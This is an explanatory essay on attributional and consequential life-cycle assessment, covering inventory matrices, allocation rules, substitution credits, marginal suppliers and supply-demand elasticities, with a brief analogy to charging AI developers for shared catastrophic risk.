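# Attributional and consequential life-cycle assessment, and what they imply for charging AI developers with risk

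## Two questions a life-cycle assessment can answer

Life-cycle assessment (LCA) is a method for estimating the environmental burdens of a product from raw material to disposal. Consultants, companies, researchers and public authorities have used it for more than thirty years to learn about products, label them and choose between them. A carbon footprint is an LCA that covers only greenhouse gases (Ekvall, 2020, *Attributional and consequential life cycle assessment*).

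An attributional life-cycle assessment estimates what share of the world's burdens belongs to a product. A consequential assessment estimates how the world's burdens would change if people made more or less of it. Two competent analysts can get very different numbers for the same product without either making a mistake, often because they have answered different questions.

### The parts of an assessment

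An analyst starts by fixing a functional unit, the amount of service against which environmental burdens are measured. *Attributional & Consequential Life Cycle Assessment* (Schaubroeck et al., 2021) gives the example of white light from a point source, 1,500 lumens for 100 hours. The unit is an amount of light rather than a lamp because a comparison between an LED and a filament bulb is only fair if both deliver the same light.

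The analyst then defines the product system, the set of linked processes that together provide the service. For the lamp, these include a copper smelter, a lamp factory, power stations and a waste plant. Each is a unit process, the smallest part of the system for which analysts collect data, and they record what goes into it and what comes out per unit of output. Some of these flows run from one process to another, as copper does from the smelter to the factory. Others, called elementary flows, pass between nature and the economy, such as ore out of the ground or carbon dioxide into the air. The analyst scales every process to the functional unit and adds up the elementary flows in a table called the life-cycle inventory.

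An inventory may list a great many substances, so the analyst converts it into a few impact indicators. For the best known, the CO2-equivalent, the analyst multiplies the mass of each greenhouse gas by its warming effect relative to carbon dioxide, usually over a century, and adds up the results. Over that period, a kilogram of methane counts as roughly 28 kilograms of carbon dioxide. By convention, the indicators concern damage to human health, ecosystems and natural resources. The international standards use the term "potential" impacts, partly because the figures combine emissions from many places and years and partly because the models behind them are uncertain.

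None of this settles which processes belong in the product system, or how much of each. Here the share and the change come apart.

### One lamp, two answers

Suppose the lamp draws 15 watts, so that 100 hours of light take 1.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Suppose also that the local grid gets 60 per cent of its electricity from hydropower and 40 per cent from gas plants that emit 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. (These figures are invented, and to keep the sum short hydropower emits nothing and the making of the lamp does not count.)

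An analyst calculates the light's share of emissions from the grid's average, which is 0.4 × 400 = 160 grams per kilowatt-hour. The share is 1.5 × 160 = 240 grams. To work out what difference the light makes, the analyst has to find out which power station increases its output when the light is switched on. If the dams already release all the water they can, the additional electricity comes from gas, and the light adds 1.5 × 400 = 600 grams.

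Both figures are right. If the grid's operator assigned its customers 160 grams per kilowatt-hour, the total would equal the grid's emissions. At 400 grams, the total would be two and a half times what the gas plants emit. But a household that wants to know how much less the grid would emit with the lamp off needs the figure of 600.

Ekvall calls the 160 grams average data and the 400 grams marginal data. The marginal figure holds for changes small enough that burdens rise linearly with output, and using a lamp is easily that small. A national fleet of electric cars may be too large, since it could change which power stations run and which ones companies build. For changes of that size, he recommends what he calls incremental data, whose value per kilowatt-hour often depends on the size of the change.

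*Digesting the alphabet soup of LCA* (Guinée, Cucurachi and colleagues, 2018), a survey of the field's terminology, lists sample questions from the literature for each type of assessment. The attributional sample is about the life-cycle impact of one kilowatt-hour from the French grid in 2006, while a consequential sample is about the effect of a decision to buy one more kilowatt-hour. The two questions look almost identical, and readers can easily miss the words "decision" and "more", which causes a good deal of confusion.

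### The definitions of 2011

The most widely used definitions come from *Global Guidance Principles* (Sonnemann and Vigon, 2011), a guide to LCA databases published jointly by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) and the Society of Environmental Toxicology and Chemistry (SETAC). *Attributional and consequential interpretations of the ISO 14044* (Weidema, 2018) reproduces them in full.

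In the attributional approach, the analyst assigns inputs and outputs to the functional unit by linking unit processes, partitioning them, or both, according to a normative rule. Linking means following the supply chain, for example from lamp to factory to smelter. Partitioning is necessary when a process has several products. A copper smelter also yields a little gold, so some of its smoke must be assigned to the gold. The rule is normative because no measurement can determine how much of the smoke belongs to the gold, so someone has to choose a rule, such as division by market value, and defend it.

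In the consequential approach, the analyst includes an activity to the extent that she expects it to change when demand for the functional unit changes. This can exclude processes that have an obvious physical connection to the product. The second calculation above excluded the hydropower dam, even though it supplies some of the lamp's electricity.

It can also bring in processes with no such tie. Brander (2021), in *The most important GHG accounting concept you may not have heard of*, describes Scottish whisky distillers who began to burn their leftover grain in place of fossil fuel. Emissions on the distillers' own books fell. But livestock farmers had been feeding that grain to their animals, and they now had to buy more soy meal, which adds to soy cultivation and so to deforestation overseas. No soy field belongs to the supply chain of whisky. A consequential account has to include the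 soy all the same, because the distillers' decision changes how much of it farmers grow. (How much, and where, is an empirical matter, and a reader of Brander's article objected that if the grain would otherwise have rotted and given off methane, burning it might be a gain. Brander agreed: the answer always depends on what would have happened instead.)

Unlike a share of a plant's emissions, a consequence can also be negative. Ekvall gives the example of Swedish plants that produce both heat and electricity. An attributional analyst divides a plant's emissions between the two products, so the heat gets a positive share. A consequential analyst studying the heat counts the plant's emissions, then subtracts the emissions avoided at other power stations, which run less because the plant's electricity replaces theirs. If those power stations are dirty enough, producing more district heating lowers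 total emissions.

Not everybody uses the 2011 wording. Ekvall prefers an older pair of definitions, in which an attributional study describes the environmentally relevant flows to and from a life cycle and a consequential study describes how such flows will change in response to possible decisions. The older attributional definition mentions neither a share nor a rule. Schaubroeck and colleagues compared the definitions in circulation and chose those of UNEP and SETAC, mainly because they held that a technical term means what its community agrees it means. That agreement is limited, however. *Six areas of methodological debate on attributional life cycle assessment* (2022) opens with the observation that LCA practitioners generally accept that there are two types, but a year earlier Schaubroeck and colleagues found no general consensus on what the two types represent.

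Some of the trouble comes from the popular mistake of distinguishing attributional from consequential studies by the period they cover or the data they use. Analysts mostly use attributional studies for the past and consequential studies for the future, but Schaubroeck and colleagues argue that either type can cover any period. An attributional study can estimate the share of burdens that will belong to steel in 2040, and a consequential study can estimate what difference a factory that closed in 1995 had made. The usual pairing of attributional studies with average data and consequential studies with marginal data also has exceptions. Ekvall gives the example of a decision-maker who can shut down an entire production system. The consequence of doing so is the system's whole burden, and dividing that burden by the system's output gives exactly the average.

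### Where the names come from

LCA results contradicted each other almost from the start. According to Ekvall, the idea of two types of assessment goes back to the early 1990s and took hold towards the end of that decade as a way to settle two long-running disputes, over which input data to use and how to handle processes with several products. In 1993 Bo Weidema, later one of the most persistent advocates of the consequential approach, complained that inventories ignored markets. An analyst who traces materials back up the supply chain learns who supplied the product, but not who will produce more when the next customer places an order. If the current supplier is already working at its limit, a different supplier will produce more.

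For some years the two types went by various names. The terms "attributional" and "consequential" come from a 2001 workshop. By 2018, Guinée and colleagues had counted six additional modes of LCA, including "anticipatory", "prospective" and "backcasting". In their view, the main divide is between attributional LCA, the only mode that models a situation as it is, and all the other modes, including consequential LCA, which explore some change to it.

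The term "attributional" may yet be replaced, at least outside LCA. The Greenhouse Gas Management Institute, which trains people in emissions accounting, now prefers "allocational". Gillenwater (2023), in *What is Greenhouse Gas Accounting?*, explains that to attribute something often means to name its cause, as when someone attributes their success to hard work, whereas an account of shares assigns responsibility without establishing causes. An earlier critic within LCA also objected that "attribution" implies causation. Schaubroeck and colleagues reply that the word has other senses and that keeping a slightly awkward name does less harm than introducing a new one.

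Gillenwater is right about the misreading, which is common, but his replacement term has a drawback. LCA practitioners already use "allocation" more narrowly, to mean dividing one process's burdens among its several products. A later instalment of *What is Greenhouse Gas Accounting?* (2023) acknowledges the clash and calls the narrower usage mistaken. Most of the LCA literature still uses "allocation" in the narrow sense and has kept the word "attributional".

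### What the ISO standards leave open

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes two standards that govern LCA, ISO 14040 on principles and ISO 14044 on requirements. Neither contains the words "attributional" or "consequential". The closest they come is a short passage in an annex to ISO 14040 that describes two possible approaches without naming them. One assigns flows and impacts to a product system, typically as an account of the product's history. The other studies the environmental consequences of possible future changes between alternative product systems. The annex wrongly relies on the contrast between past and future to distinguish the two.

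Because of this silence, attributional and consequential analysts can both claim to follow ISO 14044 while doing different things. When a process has two products, the standard first recommends not dividing the burdens between them, if possible by expanding the system to include the second product's functions. On the attributional reading that Weidema sets out, the analyst adds the second product to the functional unit and reports one result for the pair. On the consequential reading, the analyst finds out what the second product displaces on the market and subtracts the burdens of what is displaced, which gives a result for the main product alone. Weidema blames the ambiguity for a proliferation of rival guidelines, each promoting its own interpretation.

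His document of 2018 records an attempt to repair this. A drafting group proposed to add the UNEP and SETAC definitions to ISO 14044 and to have every report state which approach it takes and justify the choice in light of the study's goal. The drafters had not yet decided whether to recommend the justification ("should") or require it ("shall"). The effort stopped at a committee meeting in Berlin the same year. ISO last reviewed ISO 14044 (2006) in 2022 and confirmed it as current. Portail Qualité's *Life Cycle Assessment* (2026), a Luxembourg data sheet from August 2026, still lists the 2006 editions of both standards, with amendments from 2017 and 2020, and the only new LCA standard it shows in preparation deals with another subject. Conformity with ISO therefore does not show which question a study answers, and a reader has to look at the study's method to find out.

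### Beyond products

The two definitions can apply to things other than products, and Brander remarks that the distinction applies to every form of social and environmental accounting. Countries already keep attributional accounts of their greenhouse gases, in which each reports what it emits within its borders and the totals add up roughly to the world's emissions. A government that wants to know what closing its coal plants would achieve needs a consequential account. *The differences between allocational and consequential greenhouse gas accounting* (Gillenwater, 2025) explains that such an account compares the world with the closure to the same year without it. Any scheme that charges several parties for a common harm has to choose between these two bases. Charging for shares can cover the whole harm, but some parties will pay for damage that would have happened without them. If the scheme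 charges for consequences instead, each party pays for the difference it makes, and a polluter may owe very little for damage from its own chimneys if its competitors would otherwise have caused similar damage. A regulator who enforced an upper limit on the catastrophic risk that all AI developers together may impose would face the same choice, and would have to decide whether to charge each developer for all the risk its own systems carry or only for the risk that would vanish without it.

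## How an attributional account is computed

Most of the work in an attributional account is tracing the supply chain back from the functional unit, scaling each process to the amount that unit requires, and adding up the emissions. The difficulties come from processes that make several products at once and from supply chains too long to trace in full.

### From an order to an inventory

*A or I-A?* (Heijungs, Yang and Park, 2022), an article on how to teach the mathematics of LCA, uses an example economy with only two processes, a power station and a refinery. The table shows what one run of each process takes in (negative numbers) and gives out (positive numbers).

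| | Power station | Refinery |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel (litres) | −2 | 100 |
| Electricity (kWh) | 10 | 0 |
| Carbon dioxide (kg) | 1 | 10 |
| Sulphur dioxide (kg) | 0.1 | 2 |
| Crude oil (litres) | 0 | −50 |

(The numbers are for practice only. No real refinery gets 100 litres of fuel out of 50 litres of crude.)

Suppose the functional unit is 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. The power station has to run 100 times, which takes 200 litres of fuel, so the refinery has to run twice. Together they emit 100 × 1 + 2 × 10 = 120 kilograms of carbon dioxide. The same calculation gives 14 kilograms of sulphur dioxide emitted and 100 litres of crude oil used.

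Now suppose that the refinery also needs electricity, say 20 kilowatt-hours per run. Its two runs take 40 kilowatt-hours, which take another 8 litres of fuel, which take another 1.6 kilowatt-hours, and so on without end. Each round is 25 times smaller than the one before, and the total settles at 125 kilograms. With two processes an analyst can still do this by hand. With thousands of processes that supply one another, she needs a way to solve all the loops at once, and matrix algebra provides it:

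h = B A⁻¹ f

- f is the demand vector, which lists how much of each product the functional unit requires: here no fuel and 1,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity.
- A is the technology matrix, with a row for each product and a column for each process. In the example it consists of the table's first two rows.
- A⁻¹ is the inverse of A. It converts a demand for products into the number of times each process has to run.
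- B is the intervention matrix, which holds each process's exchanges with nature. Here it is the table's last three rows.
- h is the inventory, the total of each emission and each resource.

The derivation takes two steps. Call the unknown numbers of runs s. Everything the processes produce, less what they use up among themselves, has to equal the demand, so A s = f and therefore s = A⁻¹ f. In the first version of the example s comes out as 100 runs and 2 runs. Multiplying B by s then gives the inventory. (Heijungs and colleagues write g where this account has h.)

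The algebra assumes that a process that runs twice as often uses and emits exactly twice as much, which excludes economies of scale, capacity limits and price effects. This linearity is convenient for an account of shares because the inventories of two orders sum to the inventory of the combined order. Schaubroeck and colleagues treat linearity as one way to guarantee the additivity they require of an attributional account.

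Whether the result is attributional depends on the data the analyst puts in the columns, not on the formula. Heijungs and colleagues even remark that the equation's purpose is arguably to model the consequences of new demand. For an attributional account, the analyst normally uses average data, in which every supplier to a market counts in proportion to its share of output. For the lamp's grid in the previous section, the column for grid electricity would contain 0.6 kilowatt-hours of hydropower and 0.4 of gas power for each kilowatt-hour delivered. If she put a full kilowatt-hour of gas power there instead, the same equation would give the marginal figure of 400 grams. The data are also averaged over time. Dividing a factory's emissions for a year by its output for that year spreads the emissions from start-ups and maintenance over everything it made.

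### Two products from one plant

A matrix has an inverse only if it is square, so here there must be as many processes as products. A plant with two products adds two rows to A but only one column, and running it always makes both products. Heijungs and colleagues mention a plant that burns 30 litres of fuel to make 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity and 5 megajoules of heat. Its fuel use could be 3 litres per kilowatt-hour or 6 litres per megajoule, depending on which product one divides by. Allocation adds the missing column by splitting the plant, on paper, into two plants with one product each, and the analyst needs a rule for dividing the fuel and the smoke between them.

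A plant emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and makes 40 tonnes of X, which sells at $90 a tonne, and 60 tonnes of Y, which sells at $15 a tonne. X makes up 40 per cent of the output by mass, so dividing the emissions by mass assigns 40 tonnes to X and 60 to Y. X brings in $3,600 of the plant's $4,500 in revenue, so dividing them by revenue assigns 80 tonnes to X and 20 to Y. Either way, the two shares sum to 100 tonnes. The buyer of a tonne of X is assigned one tonne of carbon dioxide by mass or two by revenue, while the buyer of a tonne of Y is assigned one tonne by mass or a third of a tonne by revenue.

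One argument for allocating by price is that the owner runs the plant for the money, and most of the money comes from X. An argument for mass is that it does not change with the market. If the price of Y rose to $60, X's share by price would drop from 80 tonnes to 50 although nothing at the plant had changed. But if a mine yielded a great deal of copper and a trace of gold, allocation by mass would assign almost nothing to the gold, even if the gold paid for the mine. These arguments are about what ought to count, and *Controversy and consensus* (Woods-Robinson, Abeynayaka and colleagues, 2026) rightly lists allocation among the normative choices on which LCA depends.

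The preference in ISO 14044 for avoiding allocation is part of a longer ranking. *Substitution modeling can coherently be used in attributional life cycle assessments* (Provost-Savard and Majeau-Bettez, 2024) sets out that ranking. If two products only share a factory, the analyst should first collect separate data for each production line. The second option is to expand the system. Only then should she divide the burdens, preferably according to underlying physical relationships and otherwise by some other relationship, such as price. The ranking still leaves her a choice, because a product has more than one physical property.

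*The use of substitution in attributional life cycle assessment* (Brander and Wylie, 2011) calculates the emissions of ethanol made from wheat. Making a tonne of ethanol also produces 1.03 tonnes of distillers' grains, which farmers use as animal feed, and making the two together emits 2.18 tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

| Allocation rule | Ethanol (t CO2e) | Feed (t CO2e) |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.62 | 0.56 |
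| Energy content | 1.29 | 0.89 |
| Mass | 1.07 | 1.11 |

Allocating by price assigns the ethanol 50% more emissions than allocating by mass, so a fuel company with an emissions limit to meet would strongly prefer mass. Each of the three pairs sums to 2.18 only because the same rule is applied to both products. If the buyers of X in the earlier example allocated by price and the buyers of Y by mass, together they would count 140 tonnes from a plant that emits 100.

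### Where the supply chain stops

An ethanol plant buys wheat, gas and insurance. The insurer has offices, and the offices have lifts made of steel. The analyst eventually stops tracing inputs, because the next one looks too small to matter or because nobody has data on it. Leaving out the remaining inputs causes a truncation error. According to *Truncation Error Estimates in Process Life Cycle Assessment Using Input-Output Analysis* (Ward, Wenz and colleagues, 2018), every assessment built up from individual processes has this error, because the analyst always has to draw a system boundary.

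Lenzen (2000), in *Errors in Conventional and Input-Output-based Life-Cycle Inventories*, found that the error from these omissions varies with the product but can be on the order of 50 per cent. That figure is uncertain because nobody has a complete inventory to compare with. Ward and colleagues note that most methods of estimating the error compare the study with an artificially constructed complete system. The direction of the error is much clearer, because leaving out processes that emit makes a product look cleaner than it is.

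Input-output tables offer a remedy. These tables record what each industry in an economy bought from every other industry in a year. In the example that Heijungs and colleagues give, the electricity industry's output is worth 10,500 and it buys 1,000 worth of fuel, so each dollar of electricity (if the figures are in dollars) requires about 9.5 cents of fuel. A matrix of such coefficients, which economists also call A, leads to a slightly different formula:

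h = B (I − A)⁻¹ f

Here f is a demand in money, B holds emissions per dollar of each industry's output, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. An economist's A records only inputs, each per dollar of the buying industry's output, so the ones in I are needed to represent the outputs. I − A thus takes the place of A in the process version. The table covers the whole national economy, so the insurer and its lifts are included somewhere in it.

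An input-output table includes each product only as part of a broad industry. If the table has a single entry for metals, a dollar's worth of gold gets the same emissions as a dollar's worth of steel. Unlike truncation, this aggregation error can make a result too high or too low. Many analysts therefore use a hybrid assessment, with process data where they have them and input-output data for the rest. Agez, Wood and colleagues (2020) point out in *Hybridization of complete PLCA and MRIO databases* that most hybrid studies fill the gaps only in the processes specific to the case, then link these to generic background data that are themselves truncated.

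Researchers disagree about whether hybrids are more accurate. Yang, Heijungs and Brandão argued in 2017 that they need not be, because aggregation can cause a larger error than truncation. A published reply, *Hybrid life cycle assessment (LCA) will likely yield more accurate results*, accepts their mathematical proof but questions how well it represents real economies. The answer probably differs by product. Using a coarse average causes little error for a good that resembles the rest of its industry, but it could cause a large one for gold.

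*Six areas of methodological debate on attributional life cycle assessment*, by Finnveden and colleagues, concludes that there is no general answer to whether truncation hurts attributional or consequential studies more. Some practitioners hold that it hurts attributional studies more, since a consequential study in theory needs only the processes that change. The paper argues that the reverse may be true, because data on what would change are scarce, whereas input-output tables are by nature an accounting tool and fit easily into an account of shares.

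### The dispute over substitution credits

Substitution means subtracting the burdens that a co-product avoids, as the consequential analyst did for Swedish district heating. Attributional studies use it too, and practitioners disagree about whether they should.

Brander and Wylie argue that an attributional account should be an inventory of physical burdens, like a company's or a country's emissions report, and should not include credits for avoided emissions. The feed from their ethanol plant can replace soy meal, and when they credited the ethanol with the soy meal that farmers no longer needed, its footprint fell to −1.35 tonnes. None of the other methods can produce a negative number here, because the plant does not remove more greenhouse gas from the air than it emits. The credit represents emissions that never happened. Brander and Wylie found similar credits in the British government's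 2011 reporting guidelines, which listed emission factors for recycled waste that included a credit for the virgin material replaced, alongside factors for actual emissions. A company that added up the two kinds would not get its actual emissions. Calculating the credit from average data, as one standard recommended, does not solve the problem, because the credit still represents emissions that did not occur.

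Finnveden and colleagues would allow substitution, mainly because of how it works in comparisons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an incinerator burns a town's waste, emitting 100 units and generating electricity that a power station would emit 50 units to produce. A landfill takes the same waste, emits 80 units and generates no electricity. An analyst can add the power station's emissions to the landfill's, so that both options provide the same two services, and compare 100 with 130. Or she can subtract them from the incinerator's and compare 50 with 80. The incinerator's total is 30 units lower either way. Practitioners generally accept the first method in attributional work, so it seems odd to forbid the second, which uses the same components.

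This works for the comparison, but the incinerator still emits 100, not 50. Finnveden and colleagues grant that the two methods differ when a study looks at one product alone, and that the more transparent first method may be preferable there. They also reject the usual reason for banning credits, which is that all footprints must sum to the world's total. In their view, attributional studies do not generally meet that requirement. They concede that substitution could make the total wrong if the accounts have been set up to sum.

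Provost-Savard and Majeau-Bettez think that even this concession is unnecessary. In their view, emissions are missing from the ethanol example because Brander and Wylie gave the ethanol a credit for the soy meal but assigned no emissions to the feed, which counts the benefit twice. If the feed is assigned the emissions of the soy meal it replaces, the total is preserved. They show this with a plant that burns wood pellets and emits 62 grams of CO2-equivalent per megajoule of energy, of which 0.21 megajoules is electricity and 0.79 heat. The heat replaces heat from natural gas, which emits 72 grams per megajoule, so it is assigned about 57 grams. The remaining 5 of the 62 grams are assigned to the electricity, at roughly 24 grams per megajoule.

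The arithmetic is sound, within limits that Provost-Savard and Majeau-Bettez set out. The analyst must be able to identify the main product, because the shares would not add up to the total if each product were treated in turn as the main one. The by-product must also compete with something that other producers make as their main product. The repair is another allocation rule, alongside mass and price, and a rather strange one. For the ethanol plant, it assigns 3.53 tonnes to the feed and −1.35 to the ethanol, out of a total of 2.18. The total is real, but both shares depend on soy that nobody grew. The shares also add up to the total only if the farmers who buy the feed accept the 3.53 tonnes in their own accounts, when allocation by mass would have given them 1.11.

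Provost-Savard and Majeau-Bettez answer the complaint that substitution counts soy nobody grew by arguing that an attributional study describes a state of the world, and that this state can be described as the result of a substitution that has already taken place. Brander and Wylie had earlier replied to a similar argument in a European handbook that "What were the consequences of producing product A?" is simply a consequential question in the past tense. Brander and Wylie seem to have the better argument, at least under the 2011 definitions. The defenders of substitution also disagree about which data to use for the displaced product. Finnveden and colleagues expect average data, while Provost-Savard and Majeau-Bettez prefer marginal data.

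The standards have not settled the matter. In 2020 ISO amended ISO 14044, adding an annex that describes system expansion as subtracting the burdens of the products displaced. Heijungs, Allacker and colleagues (2021), in *System Expansion and Substitution in LCA*, objected that this ruled out the term's other meaning, which is to report one result for both products together, and asked ISO to list the two as separate methods. Provost-Savard and Majeau-Bettez quote a sentence from the same amendment that seems to allow the other meaning. Neither version tells an attributional analyst to avoid credits.

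Many studies that call themselves attributional use substitution. Provost-Savard and Majeau-Bettez cite a survey of studies with multi-product processes, in which 31 per cent of the self-described attributional studies did so. They also cite a separate review of 2,687 studies published between 2014 and 2018, of which 94 per cent were attributional. In August 2026, Woods-Robinson and colleagues still counted the validity of the attributional and consequential approaches, and the choice between hybrid and process-based methods, among the field's prominent disagreements.

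## How a consequential account is computed

A consequential account can use the same matrix formula as an attributional one. In *Lights and shadows in consequential LCA*, Zamagni, Guinée and colleagues reviewed around 60 articles in 2012 and concluded that the two types follow the same modelling principles but differ in which processes they include. A consequential account needs to include the suppliers whose output will change with demand, and these may not be the suppliers that deliver the goods.

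### Finding the marginal supplier

The best-known way to find these suppliers is a five-step procedure that Weidema and colleagues developed in the 1990s. Weidema described it in full in *Market information in life cycle assessment*, published by the Danish Environmental Protection Agency in 2003. The agency's companion guideline, *Geographical, technological and temporal delimitations in LCA*, applies the procedure to the redesign of an office chair. The analyst follows the steps separately for each input, such as the chair's steel or plastic.

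The analyst begins with the scale and time horizon of the change. A change is small if it doesn't alter the direction of the market, the constraints on suppliers or their costs. One manufacturer's new chair is a small change. If all carmakers switched from steel to plastics and carbon fibre, the change would be large, because the steel market might start to shrink. With large changes, an increase in demand can affect different suppliers from a decrease. Most assessments concern small changes. Weidema cites a finding that even an additional terawatt-hour of electricity affects the same technologies as an additional kilowatt-hour.

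The time horizon determines whether the change affects investment. Weidema gives the example of a factory with an old production line that is expensive to run and a new one that is cheap to run. The new line already runs at full capacity, so in a busy month the old line makes the additional goods. If demand stays high, the factory buys another machine, and the emissions from that machine are the lasting effect. Weidema advises analysts to assume a long-term change unless they know otherwise, even for a single purchase, because companies invest based on the sum of many single purchases.

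The next task is to draw the boundary of the market, which determines who could supply the additional goods. The guideline treats the chair's steel and plastic as European products because Europe was a fairly closed market for both. Drawing the boundary in the wrong place can change the answer. In 1998 Ekvall and others assumed a European market for aluminium, so that new demand in Sweden would lead to new smelting capacity in Europe. A critic replied that aluminium is traded worldwide, so the new capacity could be on another continent and run on that region's electricity. This matters a great deal because aluminium takes so much electricity to make.

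Sometimes a buyer depends on one supplier. Straw is too bulky to haul far, so a power station that burns more of it affects the nearest farms. But a contract, or even common ownership, does not prove this dependence. Suppose a company owns a power station that sells to the grid and runs at the same rate whether or not the company's machines are on. If the company switches on another machine, the additional electricity comes from the general market, even if the station is next door.

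The analyst then looks at the market's trend. If the market is growing, or shrinking more slowly than equipment wears out, companies still build new capacity, and additional demand leads them to build slightly more. If the market is shrinking faster than that, companies build no new capacity, and additional demand keeps an old plant open slightly longer. The analyst uses the trend of the whole market, regardless of the direction of the particular change. When a restaurant replaces paper tablecloths with cloth ones, it buys less paper, but if the paper market is growing, the effect is that companies install slightly less new machinery, so the analyst still needs data on modern paper mills.

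She next removes every supplier that cannot respond to the change in demand. A quota or a scarce raw material may limit a supplier's output, or its product may be a by-product of something more valuable. Farmers, for example, do not keep more cows when demand for manure rises. In the chair example, the guideline excludes electric arc furnaces, which make steel from scrap, because an order for chairs does not increase the supply of scrap. That leaves basic oxygen furnaces, which make steel mainly from iron ore.

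The analyst then picks the remaining supplier that is most sensitive to demand. According to *Identifying the marginal supply of wood pulp* (Reinhard, Weidema and Schmidt, 2010), in a growing or stable market this is the supplier with the best options for expanding or renewing its capacity, often the one with the lowest costs. In a sharply shrinking market, it is the least competitive supplier. In the guideline, the suppliers picked for the oil in the chair's plastic were the Middle East and Venezuela, where extraction was cheapest. That choice was based on a 1994 forecast that their share of world supply would rise from 30 per cent in 1991 to between 45 and 57 per cent in 2010. Venezuela's output has since fallen steeply, so an analyst would need to redo the analysis before using the result today.

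An analyst without market data can use Weidema's defaults, which assume a small, long-term change in a growing market, met by a modern and unconstrained supplier. According to the guideline, the choice of suppliers is often the largest source of uncertainty in the whole assessment. Consistent with this, Zamagni and colleagues found that analysts often identified the affected processes on different grounds and got different results. Pizzol and Scotti (2017) tried to make at least the market boundary less arbitrary by searching trade records for clusters of countries that trade a product heavily with each other, and combining this with a regression on production trends.

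Weidema (2016), in *Consequential LCA is not scenario modelling*, rejects the common view that consequential accounts require forecasts and so must be less certain than attributional ones. He argues that an analyst can observe recent changes at the margin just as she can observe recent averages. He is right that a forecast is not always necessary, but last year's marginal supplier is a good guide to next year's only while the trend and the constraints stay the same, and the analyst has to judge whether they will.

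### Suppliers that drop out

Outsiders find the results hardest to accept when a consequential account leaves out constrained suppliers. Weidema imagined a shopper objecting that a litre of milk must have come out of a cow, and asking, "Why is the cow not part of the life cycle?" In 2003, European Union quotas limited milk production, so farmers could not produce another litre when a shopper bought one. Weidema expected that litre to be taken from the least profitable use of milk, typically milk powder, so a consequential account of the purchase left out the farm.

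When a quota fixes total milk output, buying a carton doesn't change how much milk the cows give, so a consequential account can leave out the farm. The account still has to include the effects on people who would have used the milk powder made from that milk, and on whatever they use instead. If the shopper chooses organic milk, she could, in time, cause some farms to convert, even with total output fixed, and the account would then include the difference between organic and conventional farming. The EU abolished its milk quotas in 2015, so an analyst can no longer leave out the farm there on these grounds.

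*Relevance of attributional and consequential life cycle assessment* (2023) argues that buying an item in a shop cannot change the emissions from making it, because it has already been made. The purchase can only affect what happens afterwards, including what producers make next.

Weidema used ammonia, the raw material for nitrogen fertiliser, as an example of a shrinking market with a clean supplier. A modern plant in western Europe used 29 gigajoules of energy per tonne and an old plant in eastern Europe used 48. European demand was falling and nobody was building new plants, so a fertiliser company that bought more ammonia from the modern plant helped to keep an old plant open rather than causing new modern capacity to be built. Weidema thought an environmental declaration with the figure of 29 would mislead customers who used it to choose a product. Besides a warning label, Weidema suggested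 that the company either declare the figure for the old plant or make the declaration true by requiring its supplier to add clean capacity in proportion to its sales.

### Elasticities of supply and demand

Weidema's procedure usually assigns an entire change to one or a few suppliers and assumes that the others do not respond, which he acknowledges is a simplification. In many markets a new order raises the price slightly, so several suppliers produce a little more and some other buyers buy a little less. How much of the order leads to new production depends on two elasticities. The supply elasticity, s, is the percentage by which output rises when the price rises by 1 per cent. The demand elasticity, d, is the percentage by which purchases fall for the same price rise, written here as a positive number.

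In an invented market of 1,000 tonnes with s = 1 and d = 0.5, a new buyer orders 15 tonnes. If the price rises by 1 per cent, suppliers make 10 more tonnes and existing buyers give up 5. Together these fill the order, so the market balances at that price, and only two-thirds of the order is new production.

The general result follows in the same way. In a market of size Q, a small price rise of x per cent raises output by Q·s·x/100 and reduces other purchases by Q·d·x/100. For one additional unit bought, these two amounts must sum to one, so they divide the unit in the ratio of s to d:

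rise in output per unit bought = s/(s + d)

Now suppose that a supplier withdraws one unit instead. The price again rises until the market balances. The remaining suppliers replace s/(s + d) of the missing unit, and buyers do without the rest:

fall in output per unit withdrawn = d/(s + d)

The share that other suppliers take over, s/(s + d), is the replacement rate.

| | s = 1, d = 0.5 | s = 0.5, d = 1 |
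|---|---|---|
| One more unit bought: rise in output | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| One more unit bought: other buyers give up | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| One unit withdrawn: fall in output | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| One unit withdrawn: other suppliers replace | 2/3 | 1/3 |

If suppliers respond strongly to the price and buyers do not, a buyer has a large effect on output and a single supplier has a small one. The effects are reversed if buyers respond strongly and suppliers do not. Weidema's two kinds of supplier correspond to the extremes of supply elasticity. When supply is very elastic, each additional unit bought adds almost a full unit to output, but when supply does not respond to price at all (s = 0), as under the milk quotas, it adds nothing.

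The formulas hold for small changes in a competitive market where the suppliers' products are interchangeable. When a company withdraws, s has to describe the remaining suppliers. A company that makes half the world's output is too large for the approximation.

Ekvall proposed a version of this model for recycling in 2000, and IVL, a Swedish environmental research institute, sets it out in a report on recycling methods. When a household sends another kilogram of bottles for recycling, supply rises and the price of used bottles falls a little. Manufacturers then use d/(s + d) of a kilogram more, and other collectors gather s/(s + d) of a kilogram less. Ekvall's default elasticities for glass bottles were 0.5 for both supply (s) and demand (d), so half of the additional kilogram adds to recycling. For plastic bottles they were 0.5 for supply and 0.1 for demand, so only a sixth of an additional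 kilogram adds to recycling, while a manufacturer that buys another kilogram of used plastic raises collection by five-sixths of a kilogram. On these numbers, companies that want more plastic recycled should concentrate on using recycled plastic.

The numbers are weak. IVL warns that few estimates exist for recyclable materials and that the ones Ekvall used came from very old data. It also reports that Ekvall and a co-author changed the model for metals and paper in 2019. The revised model treats recycled and new material as a single market because they compete so closely. The supply of new material responds most in that market, so additional scrap mainly reduces the production of new metal. The older model still seems to hold for plastics.

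### The credit for a co-product

The elasticities also help with processes that have several products. The invented plant described earlier emits 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and makes 40 tonnes of X and 60 tonnes of Y. Suppose its owner runs it to make X, so that more demand for X means more Y as well, and that Y competes with another good whose producers emit 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne they make. If every tonne of Y displaces a tonne of that good, the other producers make 60 tonnes less and avoid 30 tonnes of emissions. The consequential analyst subtracts those 30 tonnes from the emissions assigned to X, leaving 70 tonnes.

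The matrix algebra gives the same answer. The consequential analyst fills the missing column by adding the competing producer rather than by splitting the plant. A demand for 40 tonnes of X and no Y then has only one solution, in which the plant runs once and the competitor makes 60 tonnes less Y. The inventory is 100 − 60 × 0.5 = 70.

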